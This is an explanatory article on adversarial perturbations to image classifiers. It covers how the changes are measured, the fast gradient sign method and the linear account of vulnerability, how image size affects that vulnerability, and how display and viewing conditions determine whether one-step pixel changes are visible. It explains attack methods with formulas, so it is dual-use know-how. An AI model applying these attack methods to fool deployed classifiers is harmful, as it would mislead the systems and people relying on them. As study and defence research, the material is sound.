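# Why adversarial perturbations in images escape human sight: display precision, visual thresholds and what models respond to

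## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to alter the model's output. In the best-known case, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "ostrich". Someone adds a faint, carefully computed pattern to the photograph. A person still sees the same picture, but the classifier gives a different answer, often with high confidence. Researchers have known about this weakness in neural networks since 2013 and have no full remedy for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists adversarial training and a few other methods as the most promising defences and notes that each has drawbacks, such as lower accuracy on ordinary images.

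### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for classifiers, therefore consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In the common 8-bit format these are whole numbers from 0 to 255, because eight binary digits have 256 combinations. A step is the difference between two neighbouring values, such as 120 and 121, or 1/255 of the range. Before the numbers reach the model, software usually rescales them, often so that 255 becomes 1, and stores them with many decimal places. A rescaled value can therefore change by a fraction of a step, such as a tenth, while a value in the file can change only by whole steps.

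A classifier is a function from those numbers to a score for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as F(x) = y, where x is the image as one long list of numbers and y is a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, so the answer changes when another class's probability becomes the highest.

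An attacker uses the gradient to find out which changes would bring that about. For a given image, the gradient of a score is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the score changes as that value rises. If an entry is 0.2, raising the value by a tiny amount d raises the score by about 0.2 × d; if it is −0.2, the score falls by about as much. Training a network also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's internal weights, which the attacker leaves fixed while changing the image. Computing the gradient is fast because a single backward pass through the network yields the whole list.

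### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out to test an assumption that most people in the field took for granted: that if a network classifies an image correctly, it will also classify correctly any image close enough to it. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l to an image x:

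minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the change (the L2 norm, defined below). Finding an exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they used a gradient-based search that balanced the size of the change against the classifier's error on the label l. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. In one set of examples, the classifier AlexNet labelled the original photographs correctly but labelled every altered version "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers or different training data.

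Whether a perturbation fools a classifier depends on more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The digits became hard for a person to read, but the classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

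The same paper introduced the name "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining it while helping to write the text. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based attack and published it earlier in 2013, and NIST traces adversarial examples for the simple linear classifiers in spam filters back to 2004. Goodfellow now prefers a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if it doesn't start from a clean image or the change isn't small. By that definition, a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag is an adversarial example if the photographer looked for a setting that would fool the model. The question of why people can't see the changes concerns the older, narrower sense of the term, which is limited to small changes to an existing image.

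### The panda

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with one formula, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the perturbation, θ stands for the model's weights, and J is the cost, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class y. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value goes up or down by ε, whichever raises the cost, no matter how strongly that value affects the cost.

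*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* demonstrates an adversarial perturbation on a photograph of a panda, which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the perturbation was added, GoogLeNet labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The paper's figure also shows the perturbation on its own, amplified into coloured speckle, which GoogLeNet labelled "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that people can make out no meaningful structure in that speckle.

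The caption gives the size of the change, ε, as .007. Goodfellow and colleagues equate this with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image "after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers", but they do not give the conversion. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, one step between 8-bit values would be 1/255, or about .0039, and .007 would be 1.8 steps. If they ran from −1 to 1, as is common, a step would be 2/255, or about .0078, and .007 would be 0.9 of a step. The second range would make the caption roughly right, but it is a guess about the software.

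In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the website KDnuggets, Goodfellow writes that the modification acted on 32-bit numbers and was so small that it left the 8-bit version of the picture unchanged. This does not quite fit the perturbation's size, because rounding to the nearest whole value erases only changes of less than half a step, and 0.9 of a step would round to a full one. So the most famous adversarial perturbation was between one and two steps, or slightly under one, and an ordinary image file might not have lost it.

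### Measuring the change

The limit ε applies to the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value: ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|. A perturbation with an L∞ norm of 4/255 may change every value in the image, but none by more than four steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²). Both norms are usually computed on values scaled from 0 to 1.

When each of n values changes by exactly ε, as in the fast gradient sign method, the L2 norm is ε√n. For a 224×224 colour image, √n is about 388, so changing every value by one step of 1/255 gives an L2 norm of 388/255, or about 1.5. Engineers who work on image compression often prefer a third measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the full range of the values with the root-mean-square change. When every value changes by ε, this ratio is 20 × log₁₀(1/ε) decibels. A higher ratio means a smaller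 change, and each doubling of ε lowers the ratio by about 6 decibels.

| Change to every value | ε, with values from 0 to 1 | L2 norm, 224×224 colour image | Peak signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1/255 ≈ 0.004 | 1.5 | 48 dB |
| 2 steps | 2/255 ≈ 0.008 | 3.0 | 42 dB |
| 4 steps | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.1 | 36 dB |
| 8 steps | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 12.2 | 30 dB |

These L2 norms are the largest possible for a given ε. Many attacks change some values by less than ε, and a value already at 0 or 255 can change in only one direction.

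The two norms can give very different measures of the same change. If two of the 150,528 numbers change from 0 to 1, the L∞ norm is 1, the largest possible, but the L2 norm is √2, or about 1.4, slightly less than if every number changed by one step. For the same change to every number, the L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. Changing every number by eight steps in a 32×32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a common test set, gives an L2 norm of only 1.7. On the larger image, changing every number by little more than one step would give the same L2 norm.

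Papers also differ in their units. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) keeps pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so its ε of 16 means 16 steps, or about 0.063 in the table's units. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root-mean-square change, which averaged 0.006508 over 64 images for their AlexNet examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 1.7 steps, or 44 decibels.

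The two founding demonstrations therefore belong near the top of the table. Later work on robustness mostly uses the bottom row, 8/255. Attacks don't need changes that large when the model hasn't been trained to resist them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked a standard network that identified bird species in 224×224 photographs. Its accuracy was 73.7% on clean pictures and 0.15% when the attack could move each value by a single step.

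### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Writers on the subject routinely call these changes imperceptible, and they use the word for three different things.

Sometimes people call a perturbation imperceptible because the image format cannot store it. A pixel value can rise from 120 to 120.3 in the numbers that enter a model, but an 8-bit file stores only whole numbers, so saving the picture rounds the value back to 120. Arithmetic is enough to show that no one can see this change in the saved picture, without an experiment on people.

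More often the claim is that an observer cannot detect the change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call such a perturbation "indistinguishable" because the changed image is compared with the original. They treat this as a matter of degree, measured by the probability that a person can tell the two images apart. That probability may depend on the screen, the viewing distance, the picture and the person, so researchers have to measure it.

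The word can also mean that the change doesn't affect what an observer says the picture shows. Gilmer and colleagues call such changes "content-preserving". Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture, or films it off a television screen, to get it past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see that the image has been altered, but they can still watch the same fight.

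A change can meet one of these conditions and fail another. An image file can store a one-step change, but Redgrave and Czajka's participants mostly missed it. They noticed eight-step changes more than 80% of the time. For their experiment, Elsayed and colleagues chose 32-step changes, which were large enough to notice on a screen but, in their judgement, too small to alter what a person with unlimited time would call the object.

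The literature often conflates these meanings. Elsayed and colleagues call the panda's perturbation imperceptible because, they say, a standard 8-bit PNG file could not save it. If that is right, the change is invisible in the file, but the same reasoning does not apply to changes that a file can store. Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by exactly one step and survives saving. They call such changes "impossible to detect visually" but report no test with observers. NIST describes perturbations so small that "a human correctly recognizes the images", but a person could recognize an image correctly and still notice the perturbation.

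The looseness starts to matter when the changes are larger. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential study of failed defences, assumes that two images a small L∞ or L2 distance apart "will appear visually identical". Kurakin and colleagues allow changes of up to sixteen steps because, they say, people perceive these as slight noise, "if perceived at all". But sixteen steps is twice the change that most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed.

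The usual explanation for why people miss these perturbations is that each pixel value changes by only about one step, which an ordinary 8-bit screen can display but the eye supposedly cannot detect. A model adds up the effects of all 150,528 changes, each chosen to push the scores the same way, and the total is enough to change its answer.

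## How can many changes too small to matter singly change a model's answer?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues start from the limited precision of digital images. They argue that a classifier has no good reason to give different answers for two images that differ by less than one step at every pixel value, at least when the classes are well separated. Yet even a very simple classifier can give different answers, because its output depends on a sum over all the values.

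### One weighted sum

The simple classifier in the argument is a linear model. It multiplies each of the n input values by a fixed number, the weight, and adds up the products: w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A positive sum might mean "cat" and a negative one "dog". Adding a perturbation η to the image x gives

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The attacker wants to make w·η as large as possible without changing any value by more than ε. Each product wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and it shifts the sum by

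w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight. The limit on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift grows with their number.

For a 224×224 colour image, n is 150,528. Suppose m is 0.01 and every value changes by one step, so ε is 1/255. One change moves the sum by about 0.00004, but all of them together move it by 5.9. Many linear models convert the sum s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A shift of 5.9 could raise the sum from −3 to 2.9 and the probability of "cat" from about 5% to about 95%.

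Now suppose that each value goes up or down at random, with equal probability. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only εm√n, or about 0.015, if all the weights have the same magnitude. The aligned change has √n, or 388, times the effect. (If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 310.) Both perturbations change every value by exactly one step, so they have the same L∞ and L2 norms and differ only in their pattern of signs. This is why a classifier can tolerate heavy random noise, as the one Szegedy and colleagues tested on noisy digits did, and still fail on a much smaller perturbation.

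Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent-looking, such as a photograph. The sum depends only on the part of the input that lines up with the weights, even if the rest of the picture is far stronger. A picture whose values average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25, has an L2 norm of about 217, more than 140 times the one-step perturbation's norm of 1.5. But if the signs of the weights have no relation to the picture, its positive and negative products largely cancel, typically leaving a sum about 2.2 above or below zero, while the perturbation adds 5.9.

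The premise about precision holds for each value on its own, but not always for many values together. If a wall in a photograph becomes 0.3 steps brighter, ordinary camera noise pushes more of its pixels up to the next whole value, and their average still rises by about 0.3 steps. A classifier could reasonably use that increase, and human vision also pools weak signals over an area. Adding up tiny differences is a fault only if their pattern is unrelated to what the picture shows.

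### From one sum to a deep network

A deep network consists of many layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear operation after each layer. The most common operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers favour such nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis is that they also make networks behave almost linearly over small distances. The classifier's cost J would then obey

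J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + ∇J·η.

This has the same form as the equation for the linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method makes the same substitution in the linear attack. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes a single step. If the loss curved sharply within that step, the gradient would poorly predict how the loss changes, and the attack would often fail. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treat the attack's success as evidence of linearity.

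The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression and softmax classifiers are linear models that output probabilities, the first for two classes and the second for several. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Mean confidence |
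|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These values of ε are large. On the digits, 0.25 is about 64 steps, a quarter of the whole range. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by saying that the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily, but this has no bearing on the precision of the file. On CIFAR-10, ε was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed values, which doesn't convert neatly into steps. So the error rates show that aligned changes defeat these classifiers, but not that changes below one step do. The paper's only example close to one step is a single picture, the panda. Stronger evidence for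 one-step changes came later, from experiments such as Redgrave and Czajka's with bird photographs.

The paper also directly compares aligned and random changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with added random noise, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. After ordinary training, the networks had misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training with a random +ε or −ε at every pixel gave an error rate of 86.2%, and training with noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε gave 90.4%. Training on the adversarial perturbations themselves reduced the rate to 17.9%. Random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so training on it does almost nothing to prepare the network for the aligned pattern.

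Goodfellow and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε for one digit and found that the score for each class changed along conspicuously straight segments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation more strictly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its slope can change wherever one piece meets the next. The straight line from an image to its gradient-sign version crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

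A path made of many short straight segments isn't exactly linear, but it may be nearly straight, and the number of segments doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) provide more direct evidence in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of one design by several methods and attacked them with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 steps, using an attack that repeatedly recomputes the gradient. The average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever training method was used. If curvature mattered much at this scale, networks with equal average gradient sizes should have differed more in vulnerability.

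Measurements of the decision boundary, the set of images at which a classifier's answer changes, support one part of the linear account and complicate another. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest change that would alter the answer for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for about 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and it usually stayed small in the directions between them. Adversarial images therefore fill broad, connected regions around a picture, as the linear account predicts, rather than the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested as a possibility.

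Paiton and colleagues also found, however, that ordinary networks have curved boundaries near the pictures and that adversarial training flattens them. The more robust networks were more linear in this respect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". The gradient results suggest that steepness is a better explanation, since a linear function with small slopes resists small changes.

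### Does a larger image make the attack easier?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear argument omits the growth of the original sum w·x. The shift w·η grows in proportion to n, but so does w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. Their ratio then stays constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

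Researchers tested whether having more pixels makes a classifier easier to fool. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary is set far from the training examples, to tell 3s from 7s. They used 28×28 images and then the same digits enlarged to 200×200 by interpolation. The error rate on unaltered digits was 2.7% at both sizes. Making the classifier fail on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 40 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Having 51 times as many pixels barely reduced the change needed in each one.

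The worked example shows why the objection is a strong one. Multiplying every weight by ten would multiply the shift by ten but leave all the model's answers unchanged, so a shift of 5.9 can only be judged against the original sum. With weights unrelated to the picture, that sum was about 2.2, and the perturbation could reverse its sign. If every weight were +0.01 instead, the same picture would give a sum of about 750, and 5.9 would be less than 1% of it. The effect depends on how much better the perturbation lines up with the weights than the picture does. In Tanay and Griffin's experiment, the digits lined up well because the weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, and every added pixel contributed its share to the original sum.

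But before training, software sets a neural network's weights at random, and it makes them smaller for units with more inputs so that each unit's output stays roughly the same size. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, the typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n. The shift εmn therefore grows as √n, more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted, while the original sum hardly grows at all. With m = 1/√n, a one-step change to every value moves the sum by 0.22 for a 32×32 colour image and by 1.5 for a 224×224 one, a sevenfold increase for 49 times as many inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n rule for a wide class of ReLU networks at the start of training, whatever the arrangement of their layers. The proof doesn't extend to residual networks, a common design with connections that skip layers.

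Training could undo this, so the researchers tested trained networks too. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Gradients still grew with √n, and so did vulnerability to changes of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of an 8-bit step. Accuracy on unaltered pictures did not depend on size. A network could have averaged each block of copied pixels without losing any information, but ordinary training didn't produce that solution. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size, although accuracy began to fall at about the same training strength.

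*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains a theorem about the same kind of enlargement, in which each pixel of a digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels. Every possible classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of L2 size ε if and only if every possible classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of size bε. The enlarged digit has b² times as many pixels, so bε is the same change per pixel, and enlargement does not alter the best achievable robustness per pixel. An ordinarily trained classifier was nevertheless far more susceptible on the enlarged digits. Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that extra inputs need not help an attacker, although with ordinary neural networks they usually do, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue.

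Real photographs gain detail as well as pixels when they get larger. The most thorough test so far is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), in which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Some images showed vegetable seeds, some showed dishes of food, and others came from ten AI image generators, where the task was to identify the generator. The researchers trained 192 networks, some with defences, each on images of one size. They then measured the mean squared change that was enough to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

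As the side of the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, the number of inputs rose 39-fold. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the generated images. It should have fallen 39-fold if vulnerability followed √n exactly, and not at all by Tanay and Griffin's reasoning. Results for undefended networks varied even more. For ResNet-50, a widely used design, the mean squared change fell about eightfold on food and 130-fold on the generated images. Vulnerability rose with image size in each case, but no single law of growth fits all the results.

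On the food pictures, the root-mean-square change that defeated the undefended ResNet-50 was 0.94 steps at the smallest size and 0.33 at the largest. An average change of less than one 8-bit step was therefore enough to change the model's answer. Some values will have changed by more than the average, and an 8-bit file could not store such fractional changes exactly.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varied the input size for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but under most of the attacks it was also poor at the smallest sizes. The paper suggests that this was due to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples.

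### Must a trained model be vulnerable?

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. The algebra supports that, but it doesn't show that every such model has them, and Tanay and Griffin built one that doesn't. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100×100-pixel images, which gave it 10,000 inputs. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the model separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. The formula εmn still applies to this model, but ε must be very large, because an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, a change of about 128 steps per pixel. A person would then also place the picture between the two classes.

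Whether a small change can alter the model's answer depends on how close the picture lies to the model's decision boundary. For a linear model whose boundary is w·x = 0, the shortest distance in the L2 norm is |w·x|/‖w‖₂. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, therefore gives |w·x| being much smaller than ‖w‖ as the condition for small adversarial perturbations. It also compares the model with the correct classifier, because if a change really turns a 3 into a 7, the model is right to change its answer. Adversarial examples exist if the picture lies further from the correct boundary than from the model's, or if the two boundaries point in sufficiently different directions.

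Tanay and Griffin offer an explanation for why the model's boundary lies so close to the images. Photographs vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt towards a direction of low variation and still separate the training images, but it then passes very near them. In one of their calculations, the variance of the images is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the answer for only 0.2% of the images. The tilt barely affects accuracy, but it makes the attacker's task much easier.

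*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) gives a formula for the average distance between images and a linear classifier's boundary. For two classes of equal size with mean images i and j, this distance is ½‖j − i‖cos θ, where θ is the boundary's angle of tilt. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, keeps θ small. Without enough of it, the paper's classifiers tilted to fit a few awkward training digits. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that the formula fails for neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat.

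The number of inputs can still matter indirectly, because extra inputs may offer extra directions in which to tilt. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) adds inputs by putting a plain grey border around each MNIST digit. The border is the same in every training image, so a linear model could give it almost any weights without losing accuracy, as long as its constant term compensated. But an attacker can change the border, and the paper's theory predicts that smaller L2 perturbations will suffice as the border widens, until the required size levels off.

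Some models avoid confident errors because they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. Under their attack with ε = 0.25, its error rate on MNIST was still 55.4%, but its mean confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Such networks handle ordinary variation too poorly to be a practical substitute. They also note that a sufficiently large network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function, including one that stays constant around every training image. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

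Another argument from high dimensions would make every classifier vulnerable. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves that if no class is too densely concentrated in any one region of the space of possible images, nearly every image lies close to a boundary when n is large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated this concentration for their photographs and found that the share of the space each class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as n grows. With their estimates, the theorem shows only that the probability of an adversarial example is above some negative number, which is true of any probability. Their networks still became easier to fool at higher resolution, and the researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the images or in the design of the networks.

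## What do a model and a viewer each receive from the same image file?

A classifier receives the numbers in an image file, and the sums it computes from them make it vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. A person who opens the same file sees the light that software and a screen produce from those numbers, mixed with light from the room. Whether a one-step change in a number is too small to see therefore depends on how much light it adds or removes, which varies across the picture.

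### The model's route

Before a picture reaches a model, software decodes the file and resizes the image to the model's input size. A 4,000×3,000 photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as a 224×224 input, so each pixel the model receives represents a patch of the original. The software then rescales the pixel values to floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions of a step.

This route never converts the numbers to amounts of light. Nearly all training images use sRGB, the standard colour encoding of the web, and image models expect their input in that form, as Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* A rise from 32 to 33 therefore changes a model's input by 1/255 of the range, as does a rise from 240 to 241.

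The pixel values in an image file don't specify how bright or large the picture will appear. To compare 45 image models with human observers, Cai and colleagues used test patterns that vision scientists define in physical units, so they had to assume a screen and a viewing distance. They chose a screen with a white of 400 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) and a viewer placed so that 60 pixels spanned one degree of visual angle. At that distance, a 224-pixel picture is 3.7 degrees wide, about the width of two thumbs at arm's length. They call the figure of 60 arbitrary, and for a real viewer it changes whenever they lean towards the screen, while the model's input stays the same.

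### From pixel values to light

A screen does not emit light in proportion to the pixel value. The conversion for each colour channel appears in W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, a page from the consortium that sets web standards. For a pixel value v, let C = v/255. The channel's light L, as a fraction of its maximum, is

L = C/12.92 if C ≤ 0.04045, and otherwise

L = ((C + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4.

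Luminance is the intensity of light from a surface, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength. As a fraction of white's luminance, it is 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B, where R, G and B are the L values of the red, green and blue channels. In a grey pixel all three are equal, so the luminance is L. A grey of 128, halfway up the scale, has 22% of the luminance of white.

Vision scientists usually express a small difference in luminance as a contrast, the difference divided by the average luminance around it. For a one-step change to a grey, the formula above gives a contrast of roughly

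2.4/(v + 14)

for any value above 10. (The 14 is 0.055 × 255.) One step is therefore a contrast of 5.2% at a value of 32, 1.7% at 128 and 0.9% at 240.

In absolute terms, however, a step is larger at bright values than at dark ones. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* data sheet describes a reference screen with a white of 80 cd/m². On that screen, one step adds 0.06 cd/m² at a value of 32, 0.29 at 128 and 0.66 at 240. The sRGB curve spaces dark values closely in luminance because the eye responds more to relative differences than to absolute ones, but not closely enough to give every step equal contrast. A perturbation that moves every value by one step therefore has more than five times the contrast in a dark coat that it has in a bright sky, although the limit ε is the same for both.

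Real screens only approximate the sRGB curve. In *Optimisation and Assessment of Three Modern Touch Screen Tablet Computers for Clinical Vision Testing*, Tahir, Murray and colleagues (2014) measured the light from three tablets at 33 grey values in a dark room. Luminance rose as a power of the pixel value, with exponents of 1.82, 1.98 and 2.11. For a pure power curve, the contrast of one step is about the exponent divided by the pixel value. At mid-grey, this gives 1.4% to 1.6% for these tablets, slightly below the sRGB figure of 1.7%.

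All these figures assume that red, green and blue change together, but an adversarial perturbation usually changes each channel separately. At a grey of 128, one step in blue alone is a luminance contrast of 0.12%, compared with 1.2% for green alone. If green rises by a step while red and blue fall by one, the net contrast is 0.7%, and the pixel also becomes slightly greener. If the sign of the step is independent in each channel, the average luminance contrast is about 72% of its value when all three change together. The rest of the change is a shift in colour, which people may also be able to see.

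### What the room adds

Screens reflect some of the light that falls on them. If the reflection adds the same luminance V everywhere, the difference between two neighbouring areas stays the same, but their average luminance rises from L to L + V (both in cd/m²). This multiplies their contrast by L/(L + V), which is close to 1 in bright areas and can be very small in dark ones.

In its rules on legible text, W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* accounts for typical reflected light by adding 5% of the luminance of white to every colour. On the 80 cd/m² screen, that adds 4 cd/m², about what a surface reflects if it scatters 6% of the light falling on it in a room lit at 200 lux. The table gives the one-step contrasts with this 4 cd/m² included, first for that screen and then for one five times as bright.

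| Grey value | Luminance, 80 cd/m² screen | One step, no reflection | One step, 4 cd/m² reflected, 80 cd/m² screen | One step, 4 cd/m² reflected, 400 cd/m² screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2 cd/m² | 5.2% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 4.1 cd/m² | 3.1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 128 | 17.3 cd/m² | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 192 | 42.2 cd/m² | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 240 | 69.7 cd/m² | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

On the dimmer screen, the reflection removes nearly all the extra contrast of the dark areas. No step on the scale then exceeds about 1.6%, and near black a step falls to 0.6%. The brighter screen keeps much more of that contrast, and current tablets and phones are closer to it in brightness. The brightest tablet Tahir and colleagues measured had a white of 428 cd/m².

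The angle of the screen can affect contrast more than the amount of light in the room. Tahir and colleagues shone a diffuse lamp on three tablets in an otherwise dark booth. When the screens squarely faced the measuring instrument, contrast changed by about 1% at most. Tilting the tablets by 45 degrees under the lamp reduced contrast by 45% on one and 59% on another, but by less than 5% on the third. A one-step change that is just visible on a desk monitor at night could easily disappear on a tablet tilted under a ceiling light.

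### What the panel can display

The usual explanation also depends on the screen's precision, which varies. An 8-bit panel has 256 levels for each colour, one for every value in an ordinary file. Many cheaper or faster liquid-crystal panels have only 6 bits, or 64 levels, so neighbouring levels are about four steps apart on the file's scale. On its own, such a panel would not show most one-step changes.

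6-bit panels make up the missing levels by temporal dithering, also called frame rate control. To show a value of 121, a panel might display 120 in three frames out of four and 124 in the fourth. The frames change so fast that the viewer sees roughly the average, though some people notice a slight flicker, mostly in dark tones. A one-step change in the file therefore appears on the panel as a small change in the average over several frames.

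A 10-bit panel has 1,024 levels, about four for each step of an 8-bit file. It can't add precision that the file lacks, so an ordinary 8-bit picture still has only 256 values per channel. Many screens sold as 10-bit are 8-bit panels that reach the finer levels by dithering. Laboratories also use dithering. For their banding experiment, Kim, Azimi and Mantiuk (2020) got 8 bits per channel from their panel and two more by dithering in both space and time.

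A viewer's screen normally shows a one-step change, either as a steady difference in luminance or as an average over frames. If people miss the change, it is lost somewhere between the surface of the screen and the viewer's answer.

### Banding: when one step shows

A single step in pixel value can be visible in a smooth gradient. Suppose a clear sky brightens from 180 to 190 across 1,000 pixels. An 8-bit file stores it as flat bands about 100 pixels wide, each one step brighter than the last. Near the middle of that range, the contrast at each edge is 1.2%. People often see these edges as contours that the real sky does not have, an effect engineers call banding.

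Banding remains a nuisance in professional video. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,200 ratings of 160 clips by 45 viewers and describes banding as typical of sky, water, fog, sunsets and night scenes. It is often more visible in high-quality clips than in poor ones. The researchers also found five videos with large smooth gradients that showed no visible banding even after compression. The study can't show whether a single 8-bit step is visible, because video compression rounds more coarsely than the 8-bit format does and can leave edges of several steps.

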